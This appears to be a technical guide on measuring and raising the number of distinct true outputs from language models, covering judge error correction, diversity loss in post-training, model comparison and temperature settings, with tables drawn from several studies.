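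The sales job doesn't require web search. The script that groups statements by their formulas can also check them against the table, so people can concentrate on the statements that don't translate cleanly into formulas. If a model judges the statements directly, worked examples of borderline cases should help. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine examples to the prompt improved fact-checking by 11 of the 12 general-purpose models they tested.

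### Wrong answers, abstentions and missing answers

Factual benchmarks with short answers avoid the splitting step. Each question has one reference answer, and a model usually grades the responses against it. SimpleQA, a widely used set of such questions, has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. An abstention, such as "I don't know", is graded as not attempted.

Whether abstentions count in the denominator can change which model looks best. Amatya and colleagues gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions to the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to versions of it trained with methods meant to improve factual accuracy. Four of the results were:

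| Version | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 21.5% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0% | 4.9% |

FLAME had the best accuracy on the questions it attempted because it abstained more, but it gave slightly fewer correct answers than the original model. FactGRPO gave the most correct answers, but also more than three times as many wrong answers as the original. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

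Some benchmarks need a further grade for partially correct answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave it to answers that were right but either more or less specific than the reference, such as a year where the reference gives a full date. They put unattempted and unverifiable answers in a separate class, then calculated accuracy from the correct and incorrect answers alone. Excluding the other answers made little difference in their study, where they were under 5% of the total.

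Excluding responses that contain no answer would be misleading for a configuration that often fails to produce one. A response may reach its length limit before the reasoning ends, or turn into gibberish at a high temperature. Suppose one configuration gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers in 100 calls, and another gives 45 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 50 responses with no answer. Excluding those 50 responses puts the second configuration ahead, with 90% accuracy against 80% for the first, although only 45% of its calls gave a right answer.

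A user who gets an abstention at least knows to look elsewhere, so it makes sense to count abstentions and missing answers separately. The same issue arises in long text when a response contains no claims. The FAITH version gave mostly one-word replies to a set of general factual prompts. Its share of supported claims was 10.1% when responses without claims scored zero, and 78.1% when Amatya and colleagues left them out. For the sales job, if a configuration returns 24 statements instead of 30, the six missing ones should be recorded.

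### Counting the different true outputs

Multiplying the accuracy of a set of outputs by its distinct count does not give the number of different true outputs in the set. Suppose a configuration returns six statements about the sales table. Three make the same true claim in different words, that Store 2 is Company A's best store. Two make the true claim that Company B outsells Company A in Store 1, where B sold 60 units and A sold 40. The last makes the false claim that Company A outsells Company B overall, when A sold 165 units and B sold 190.

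| Meaning | Statements | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Store 2 is A's best store | 3 | Yes |
| B outsells A in Store 1 | 2 | Yes |
| A outsells B overall | 1 | No |

Suppose a model lists six statements. Five are true but state only two different facts, and the sixth is false. Accuracy is 5/6 and the distinct count is 3, so their product is 2.5, but the distinct correct count is 2. The product is too high because the true statements are repeated and the false one is not. It can also be too low. If four of the six statements made the same false claim and the other two stated different true facts, the product would be 2/6 × 3 = 1, although the distinct correct count would still be 2.

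The safest order is to check every statement first and then group the true ones. Grouping first should require only one check per group, since statements that mean the same thing are either all true or all false. But if the grouping program groups "Company A sells most in Store 3" with "Company A sells most in Store 2", a single check will give the wrong result for one of them. Counting ambiguous statements separately shows how much the result depends on them.

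When a complete list of valid answers exists, the number of distinct correct answers can be expressed as a percentage of that list. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines coverage as the share of valid answers that appear in a system's output, so false answers don't count as variety. Across 100 requests to write about a famous physicist, the tested models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list. A set of outputs with nine of the fifteen true comparisons between two sales figures covers 60% of them, but no complete list exists for the other kinds of statement.

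Results about variety are hard to interpret when nobody has checked whether the outputs are true. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) split 1.7 million responses from 27 models into 70 million claims and calculated the effective number of different claims on each topic. Smaller models scored higher than larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models memorise more and so return to the same material. However, they did not check whether the claims were true, so some of the smaller models' extra variety may have come from invented claims. They write that diversity should be considered together with factuality.

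### How judge errors affect the comparison

A model that judges truth makes two kinds of mistake: it can reject a true statement or pass a false one. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of true statements it passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of false statements it rejects. If the real accuracy is θ, the expected share of statements that pass is

`p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)`

The second term is the false statements that a judge passes by mistake, and it grows as accuracy falls. Suppose the judge passes every true statement and 10% of false ones. Configuration 1 produces 30 statements about the sales table, 29 of them true. Configuration 2 also produces 30, but only 15 are true, and the false ones are all different.

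| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 29 | 15 |
| False statements | 1 | 15 |
| False statements passed, on average | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Real accuracy | 96.7% | 50% |
| Judged accuracy | 97% | 55% |
| Real distinct correct count | 14 | 13 |
| Judged distinct correct count, on average | 14.1 | 14.5 |

The judge raises the measured accuracy of Configuration 2 by five points and that of Configuration 1 by almost nothing. The ranking by accuracy stays the same, but the ranking by distinct correct count changes. True statements often repeat a fact already on the list, while each false statement in this example forms a new group if the judge marks it as true. False statements that pass therefore have an especially large effect on the distinct correct count, which is the measure that matters most for the job.

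Real judges can be much less reliable than this one. With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck caught 56% of unsupported sentences and passed 87% of supported ones. With GPT-5.1, it caught 80% but passed only 67%. A strict judge can also underestimate the accuracy of varied output. For example, "Company A sells most in the store where Company B sells least" takes more steps to verify than a simple comparison, so a judge may reject it more often even though it is true.

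Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating both error rates from a sample that people have labelled, then solving the equation for the real accuracy:

`θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)`

For Configuration 2 this gives (0.55 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.9, which is the real accuracy of 50%. The estimate can only be as reliable as the labelled sample. In one of their examples, with a judge of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points took about 200 human labels. The formula corrects the accuracy but not the distinct correct count, because it cannot identify which of the passed statements are false. To correct that count, people should check the statements that passed, starting with those that are alone in their group.

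The correction can fail if the judge's error rates differ between configurations. Suppose two configurations are both 80% accurate, and the judge marks every true statement as true. If it also marks 10% of the first configuration's false statements as true and 40% of the second's, perhaps because the second's are more fluent, the judged accuracies are 82% and 88%.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's accuracy could depend on which of two models had answered the questions, which came from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Fiedler summarised the judge's quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On the biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ranked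 the wrong model higher, with high statistical confidence.

Raw scores are no safer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that confidence intervals calculated from them almost always contained the true value in some comparisons and never did in others. Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. For the sales job, that means labelling a random sample of statements from every configuration.

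## Choosing the model

The model sets the probabilities that every other setting adjusts. Raising the temperature makes an unlikely answer somewhat more likely, but an answer the model almost never gives will stay rare. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually makes outputs more accurate and less varied.

Suppose three imaginary models each write one statement about the sales table in each of thirty separate calls.

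| Model | True outputs | How the true outputs are spread | Different true statements in 30 calls, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 5% on each of 12 facts | 9.4 |
| Post-trained model | 98% | 30% on each of 3 facts, 1% on each of 8 more | 5.1 |
| Weak base model | 10% | 0.83% on each of 12 facts | 2.7 |

The first base model gives almost twice as many facts as the post-trained one, but it also writes about twelve false statements that someone has to remove. The weak base model spreads its true statements just as evenly but gives the fewest facts. A base model with this even spread has to be right about 22% of the time to give as many facts as the post-trained model.

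### Where a model loses variety

Model output is somewhat less varied than the training data even without post-training. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, took short passages from the training data of three open model families, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, and had the models continue the first few tokens. They measured variety with a version of the Vendi score that discounts differences between the openings. OLMo's training data scored 339 and its continuations 297 under plain sampling, a drop of 12%. The drop was 8% for both Pythia and GPT-Neo. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the result may not carry over to whole statements.

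Post-training can remove far more diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this loss in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers published a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. These included the base model, three checkpoints from the Think line, which produces a reasoning model, and three from the Instruct line, which produces a model that answers directly.

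Both lines go through the same three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards, for instance when its answer passes a check. The other six checkpoints, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 outputs at a temperature of 0.6 and compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. They used four measures: the variety of n-grams, the mean distance between embeddings, the Vendi score, and a classifier's labels for whether the outputs imply or contradict one another. The table shows how embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage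 of the base model's distance and averaged over all tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety at fine-tuning, where it learned from responses written by just two other models. The Instruct line learned from a wider range of sources and lost more at preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects where the loss occurs. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct fine-tuning began from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its variety. Instruct fine-tuning restored some of that variety, perhaps because its data was broader or perhaps because any further training would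 have done so. Both lines ended at about the same level, so choosing between the finished models makes little difference to variety.

The Vendi score of the 16 outputs fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models. The outputs often became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. For stories, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

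Less random sampling explains little of the loss of variety. Switching the base model from its recommended sampling settings, with a temperature of 1, to the experiment's settings reduced its embedding distance by 11%, whereas Think fine-tuning reduced it by 62%. Suppressing the Think models' reasoning did not restore the variety either. Karouzos and colleagues infer that changing how a model is used after training cannot solve the problem on its own, but they only repeated the same prompt. When Kirsten and colleagues asked models for several people in a given profession, or for alternatives in follow-up messages, every model they tested named more distinct valid people than it did in the same number of independent calls. Trained models can therefore still be able to give answers that they rarely give by default.

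### When lost variety is only lost error

Varied mistakes raise a diversity score, so a more accurate model can look less varied. To separate this effect from a real loss of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues also measured embedding distance among only the correct outputs, on six tasks where a program could check the result. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column shows the share of the loss that errors do not explain, which is the drop in distance among correct outputs divided by the drop among all outputs.

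| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs only | Loss not explained by errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about format (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
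| Programming functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's own estimates of this share are 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP estimate is well below the 62% that the averages imply, so the size of the real loss on MBPP is uncertain. The correct-only averages also leave out prompts where a model had fewer than two correct outputs, so the base model's figures probably cover an easier set of prompts.

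On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was in failed programs, so the loss doesn't matter. IFEval is closer to the sales job because many different responses can be right. The base model followed the instructions in about 7 of every 16 outputs and the Instruct model in about 13. The base model's correct outputs were fewer but more varied, with a Vendi score of 3.2, compared with 2.1 to 2.3 for the finished models. Some of that variety may be worthless, though, because IFEval checks requirements such as length or format, which a rambling response can meet.

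Training for accuracy does not always reduce variety. One RL-Zero checkpoint, rewarded for following instructions, met the IFEval requirements 60% of the time, compared with 45% for the base model. Its correct outputs were also more varied, with a Vendi score of 3.9. However, it solved only half of the school mathematics problems on the first try, while the finished Think model solved 93%.

Whether a less accurate model is worth using depends on how often it is right and whether someone can remove its errors. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts, every model in the study, including the base model, got at least one correct answer on 94% to 97% of the problems. On MBPP, the base model solved 24% of the tasks in one attempt and the Instruct model solved 38%, but with 16 attempts they solved 54% and 53%. On HumanEval, the base model solved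 only 14% of the tasks even with 16 attempts, while the Instruct model solved 98%.

These figures count problems solved, not different correct answers. They still show that a filter, such as a set of tests, can make up for low accuracy, but that it helps little when correct outputs are very rare. Low accuracy also limited how many different working programs base models produced in Shypula and colleagues' study.

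### How many different claims models make

Karouzos and colleagues compared stages of training within one model family, while Wright and colleagues compared 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. Wright and colleagues gave each model 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, which included particular people and events as well as general subjects such as democracy. They scored the models by the effective number of different claims per topic.

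A sample with a fixed number of claims can cover nearly all the claims a repetitive model would produce but miss many of those a varied model would produce. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each model's full range of claims its sample covered, and cut the samples down until the coverage was equal.

The effective number of claims rose from one generation to the next in every family except Qwen. The largest jumps came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 made more than five times as many different claims as GPT-4o. Larger models made fewer different claims than smaller ones. In Wright and colleagues' statistical model, medium-sized models had an effective number of about 910 claims per topic. Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, had about 219 more, and large models, with at least 27 billion, had about 186 fewer. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, so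 the comparison by size covers only the other three families.

All 27 models produced a less diverse set of claims than an ordinary web search. The effective number of claims averaged 3,110 per topic in up to forty pages from a Google search, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model. The real gap is probably larger, because the search results covered less of their full range of claims than the models' samples did of theirs. Giving the models passages from the search results raised their effective number by about 657, so part of the gap came from relying on what the models recalled unaided.

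The rise over time does not necessarily contradict the evidence that models are converging, because the studies measured different things. When Wright and colleagues applied the embedding method from the Artificial Hivemind study to the responses in their own study, the effect of model size and most of the improvement over time disappeared. That method can miss changes in individual claims.

The prompts also differed. Wright and colleagues combined the responses to 200 requests, so a model could score well by saying different things in an essay and in a news summary. Qiu and colleagues, who found newer models more repetitive, compared responses to the same prompt. Newer models may therefore make more varied claims across many prompts while becoming more predictable on each one. Calling a model repeatedly with one prompt about the sales table is closer to what Qiu and colleagues measured.

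### Are bigger or better models less varied?

Bigger models' outputs often look less varied, both in NoveltyBench and in the study by Wright and colleagues. But neither study measured whether the outputs were true, so they don't show that small models produce a wider variety of true outputs.

Liu and colleagues had 18 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, list up to 50 answers to each question. To measure variety and quality together, they added up the quality of the different answers and divided by the highest possible total. On 1,000 prompts from real users, the model with the highest average score was one of the smallest, OLMo-2 with one billion parameters. About 43 of its 50 answers were different, but their average quality was about 3 out of 10. A model with 14 billion parameters did best on a smaller set of hand-picked prompts. On simple questions with a fixed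 list of right answers, such as naming a country in North America, the models scored nearly the same.

The best model also varied by prompt. Picking the best one for each user prompt would have raised the score from 23.8% to 33.0%, with slightly fewer different answers but much better ones. Picking by size or family would not have achieved this, because models of different sizes and families did best on different prompts. The quality scores predict human preference, so the ranking could change if only true answers counted.

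A model's general ability is a poor guide to how varied its output is, because size, post-training and release date can each push variety in a different direction. In the study by Wright and colleagues, GPT-5 was the newest model and probably the most capable, and it made the largest number of different claims. In the Olmo experiment, post-training made the models better but less varied than the base model of the same size.

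Studies from 2026 that include frontier models, the most capable at the time, still find strong repetition. Kirsten and colleagues tested ten models, several of them frontier models, with requests such as a short story about a well-known chemist. Ten responses to the same prompt contained an average of 1.9 to 4 different valid names, depending on the model. Together, the ten models named only 2% to 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession. Different models favoured different people, so switching models may produce new answers even when the number of different answers stays the same.

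A model may also have few valid answers left when asked for more. When Kirsten and colleagues kept asking for names and excluded those already given, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight model, were invalid.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared fiction by people with fiction by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. An automatic judge took one story and decided which of two candidates, written for the same prompt, had the closer plot. When one candidate came from the same model as the first story, the judge picked it 80% to 90% of the time for most of the frontier models and for open-weight models with around 30 billion parameters, and 73.9% of the time for Kimi K2.5. When the first story and one candidate were by people, the judge picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time.

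The frontier models were thus about as repetitive as the much smaller ones. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of a sample of comparisons, which is enough to trust a gap this large but not small differences between models. Plots are also neither true nor false, so the result cannot be used to rank models for factual work. Liu and colleagues included tasks with right answers, and they too found that no frontier model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families was best on every task. Developers have since released newer versions of these models, which users have to test directly.

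### Comparing candidate models

Since no general ranking of models exists, choosing one requires a small test on the task itself. The procedure below starts with accuracy, because a model whose answers are varied but almost never right wastes calls and checking time.

1. Generate a trial batch from each candidate and check how many outputs are true. If nobody will check the final list, keep only the most accurate models. If a script or a person will remove the false statements, a much lower accuracy is acceptable.
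2. When errors can be filtered, add an older model, a smaller one or a base model to the shortlist. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so its prompt should look like the start of a document, such as a table followed by the first few statements about it.
3. Have every model on the shortlist produce the same number of outputs for the same task, and repeat the test several times. Check the outputs, group the true ones by meaning, and compare the average distinct correct count.
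4. Record how many false outputs each model produced and what the calls cost, since a long list of true statements may not be worth the work of filtering it.

For someone who wants thirty statements, comparing models on equal numbers of outputs is fairer than comparing them at equal coverage, the method Wright and colleagues used. Their method estimates a model's total variety, but the user needs to know how much of it will appear in thirty statements. Models also differ in how high a temperature they tolerate, so the first comparison should use the temperature each developer recommends.

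The test should use the same kind of prompt and output format as the real job. Liu and colleagues took the models that did best when asked to list every answer and gave them a prompt that asked for one answer per call. These models scored 14.7%, below the 18.5% that a single fixed model achieved with that prompt. According to *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026), models give less varied answers in structured formats than in ordinary chat. If a program will read the sales statements as structured data, a comparison made in a chat window will probably overstate how many different statements the program will receive.

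## Setting the temperature

Some models do not let users change the temperature, so the first step is to check that the setting works. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for programmers, tells them to remove temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 states that a request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error, as it already did with Claude Opus 4.7. (Top-k is a truncation sampler that keeps the k most probable tokens.)

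| Model | Can users set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because users cannot switch reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes, but not together with top-p |
| Open-weight models that users run themselves | Yes |

The entry for Haiku 4.5 comes from an older Anthropic guide, and the one for Sonnet 5 comes from the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A request to Sonnet 5 that includes a temperature succeeds, but the temperature has no effect. Someone who compared five temperatures on Sonnet 5 would have five batches from the same configuration, and might mistake chance differences for an effect of temperature.

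The rules for setting temperature can change with each release. Anthropic's *Migration guides* include a separate guide for each newer model, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so users should check the one for their model. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at a temperature of 0.3 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only at 1.0. Their study does not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts other values.

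When a model's temperature is fixed, separate calls can still return different text because the temperature isn't fixed at zero. The default in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces is 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026). Any further variety has to come from the prompt or from another model. With a model such as GPT-6.1 Terra, users can control the temperature only by giving up reasoning, which is probably not worth it when the statements need arithmetic.

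### How errors add up over a text

The four next-token probabilities from the earlier example, 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, show why a higher temperature reduces accuracy. Suppose the first three tokens are valid, the fourth is always a mistake, and the model chooses among these four tokens 20 times in a row. At T = 1, each choice is valid with probability 0.98, so the whole output is valid with probability 0.98^20, or 67%.

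| | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake at one step | 0.07% | 0.5% | 2% | 8.3% |
| Chance that all 20 steps are valid | 98.5% | 90% | 67% | 18% |
| Effective number of valid choices per step | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Different valid outputs in 30 calls, on average | 24 | 27 | 20 | 5 |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 adds about a quarter to the effective number of choices at each step but removes almost three quarters of the valid outputs. The number of different valid outputs is highest between T = 0.5 and T = 1. At T = 0.5 nearly every output is valid, but the most probable one appears about five times in thirty calls. At T = 1 there are almost no repeats, so raising the temperature further only adds invalid outputs.

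Real text is less uniform, with one token nearly certain at most positions and a real choice at only a few. The table also counts different token strings separately, though many would express the same fact. But errors accumulate in the same way as the output gets longer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of causing an error, a 15-token statement has a 1.5% chance of containing one, and a list of thirty such statements has a 36% chance. A wrong digit spoils only one statement, but if the text turns into gibberish, everything after that point is lost.

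### Why temperature cannot pick out the valid tokens

Raising the temperature does harm because some of the extra probability goes to invalid tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute this to failures of order calibration and shape calibration. A distribution has order calibration if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It has shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs that begin with it. For example, if twelve true statements could begin with "Company" and six with "Store", "Company" should be twice as probable as "Store".

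One of their tests shows how order calibration fails. After Qwen3.5-35B started a story with "In", the researchers made it continue from tokens lower and lower in its ranking. The token ranked 507th completed the word "Inebriated" and led to a story that a judge model scored 10 out of 10. The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded" and led to a story that scored 7. A truncation sampler that keeps the token ranked 507th must also keep the one ranked 208th.

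These small losses compound. Suppose a text has m positions where any cutoff strict enough to exclude nearly all invalid tokens also excludes a fixed share of the valid continuations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if a cutoff rule produces valid outputs with probability 1 − δ or more, the share of all valid outputs that it can still reach is at most

`(1 − δ)^(−C) × e^(−c·m)`

where c and C are positive constants. The share shrinks exponentially as m grows. A rule that has to produce valid text 90% of the time can be lenient at only a limited number of positions, however long the text is, and it loses valid options at all the others. If it loses 10% of them at each of 20 positions, only 12% of the valid outputs remain within reach.

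Another theorem in the paper covers temperature and assumes that the order is perfect. If the probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next, and the valid tokens hold the top ranks, any temperature that keeps validity at 1 − ε or more also gives

`diversity ≤ e^(−m·c(ε))`

Here m is the number of positions with more than one valid token, and c(ε) approaches ln 2 as ε approaches 0. Diversity is the effective number of valid outputs divided by the number of possible ones. A distribution sharp enough to exclude nearly all invalid tokens also favours the top valid token over the other valid ones. When almost no errors are allowed, the limit on diversity is close to 2^(−m), or about one in a million for 20 positions.

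This is less of a problem for someone who needs only thirty outputs. The worked example has 3^20 valid outputs, about 3.5 billion. The effective number is about 720 at T = 0.5 and 4.8 million at T = 1, which are tiny shares of the total but far more than thirty. Every wording also counts as a separate output in the theorems, so we can't use them to predict how many different facts a batch will contain.

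The researchers looked for both failures in 14 models. To judge whether a token was valid, they had the model continue from it and the judge model rate the result. Even the best possible cutoff at each position excluded some valid tokens or admitted some invalid ones, and this trade-off worsened over the three successive positions they examined. Larger models did only slightly better.

Other experiments used tasks with a known set of valid answers. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a random US state, a cutoff rule given the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full validity and full diversity. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, but ordinary truncation samplers could not locate the boundary between them. When the task was to generate random numbers, the trade-off between validity and diversity became steeper as the sequence grew from two numbers to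 four.

The researchers also tried sampling the first two tokens of each text only from tokens they had found to be valid. The mean embedding distance between outputs was then 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best truncation sampler and 0.25 for sampling without a cutoff, each at the settings that gave the most variety with at least 80% validity. The results varied by about 0.15 around these averages, so the gap between the first two is uncertain. The evidence is stronger for acceptable text than for true statements, because most of the prompts asked for creative work such as stories, jokes and poems, and the judge rated grammar and overall quality as well as sense.

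### When accuracy collapses

Raising the temperature reduces accuracy much more in some models than in others. La Rosa tested 13 open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. Each model answered every question three times at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, without a truncation sampler. On MMLU-Pro, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy between 0.7 and 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The table shows four of the six models, followed by two of the seven.

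| Model | Accuracy at 0.7 | At 1.0 | At 1.3 | Hit the length limit at 0.7 | At 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 38% | 10% | 11% | 86% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 47% | 36% | 27% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 59% | 33% | 29% | 43% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39% | 41% | 22% | 47% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63% | 65% | 60% | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 61% | 65% | 10% | 12% |

At temperature 1.3, many outputs from the six fragile models ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. The share of such outputs rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of completed wrong answers stayed flat or fell. La Rosa's examples of broken output begin with sensible reasoning and then turn into a string of unrelated words. The answers that Llama-3.1-8B finished at 1.3 were right 79% of the time, the same as with greedy decoding on the same questions, but there were only 19 of them. Hermes-3's finished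 answers were 16 points less accurate than with greedy decoding.

The results fit the idea that errors build up over a text. Solutions to the mathematics problems were about half as long as answers to the MMLU-Pro questions, and only two models, both Llama models, lost more than 12 points on the mathematics problems. The robust models also broke down at higher temperatures, sometimes suddenly. Gemma-3-12B lost 3 points on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 1.3, 39 points at 1.5, and all its accuracy at 2.0.

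Post-training affects how much accuracy a model loses at higher temperatures. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B come from the same base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama-3.1 lost 38. The software doesn't explain these losses, since Llama-3.2-3B lost about as much when La Rosa ran it with a different program at full precision.

La Rosa concludes that only Llama-3.1-8B had lost accuracy by temperature 1.0. Hermes-3 also fell from 47% to 36%, but in a repeat of the test it scored 43% at both temperatures. With 50 questions and three attempts at each, chance can produce differences this large. All 50 MMLU-Pro questions were about business, but a smaller test with questions from all subjects also found that Llama-3.1-8B lost much more accuracy than two robust models.

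The main experiment had reasoning mode off. In a small check on 25 questions with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 3 in the main experiment. A reasoning model generates much more text before it answers, so it may well be more sensitive to temperature, but one model and 25 questions are not enough to settle this.

### Is accuracy safe below 1?

Renze and Guven found no significant effect of temperature between 0 and 1 on accuracy in multiple-choice exams in law, medicine, mathematics and other subjects. They tested nine models from 2022 to 2024, with ten attempts at each question. When they raised the temperature further for GPT-3.5, its accuracy began to fall soon after 1.0 and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text was incoherent.

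The study could have missed a small effect, since eight of the nine models answered only 100 questions, and most showed a slight decline. GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 questions and also showed no significant change overall. Its results on two of the ten exams differed significantly between temperatures, but its average scores on those exams were similar. At temperature 0, it tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten, while at higher temperatures its answers to the same question varied.

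That pattern helps explain why another study's results seem to conflict. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested five models on questions from three factual benchmarks, asking each question ten times at each temperature tested, from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose for every model and benchmark. In the worst cases, the small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

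Fastowski and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers one question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and that each question has only one wrong answer the model might give. Its average accuracy is 50%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the first question right and the second wrong, which is also 50%. If a study drops the second question because the model got it wrong at temperature 0, accuracy seems to fall from 100% at temperature 0 to 60% at temperature 1.

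Fastowski and colleagues present their result as contradicting Renze and Guven's, but the two are compatible. Renze and Guven measured average accuracy, while Fastowski and colleagues measured how easily a model loses a correct answer it already has. Fastowski and colleagues also misstate the earlier finding as covering temperatures from 0 to 1.6 instead of 0 to 1.

The second question matters for the sales job because each statement is true only if the model chooses the right token at a few sensitive positions. The model can correct a mistake later in a long solution, but it has no room to correct a wrong digit in a one-line statement. Answers in the factual tests were at most five tokens long, so rambling cannot have caused most of the loss of accuracy there.

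As the temperature rose, answers that were numbers or places tended to be the most stable, and names of people the least. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that numbers are more stable because they take fewer tokens, which leaves fewer chances for an error. A model's initial uncertainty about a fact only roughly predicted the temperature at which it would start to get that fact wrong. The correlation was −0.48 on average for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

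The studies suggest that raising the temperature to about 1 usually does not reduce average accuracy, although some models start to lose accuracy there. Renze and Guven recommend 0 for problem-solving because it makes results repeatable, so their advice does not suit separate calls meant to produce varied output.

### How much variety a higher temperature adds

Some loss of accuracy might be worth it if higher temperatures produced many new ideas. For an appendix to their study of idea diversity, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 990 ideas for fitness products at each temperature, in 99 separate sessions of ten ideas each. They sorted the ideas by health goal, psychological need and product form, using 28 categories in all.

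| Source of the 990 ideas | Categories used | Different combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at 1.0 | 22 | 89 |
| GPT-4o at 1.5 | 23 | 97 |
| People | 28 | 209 |

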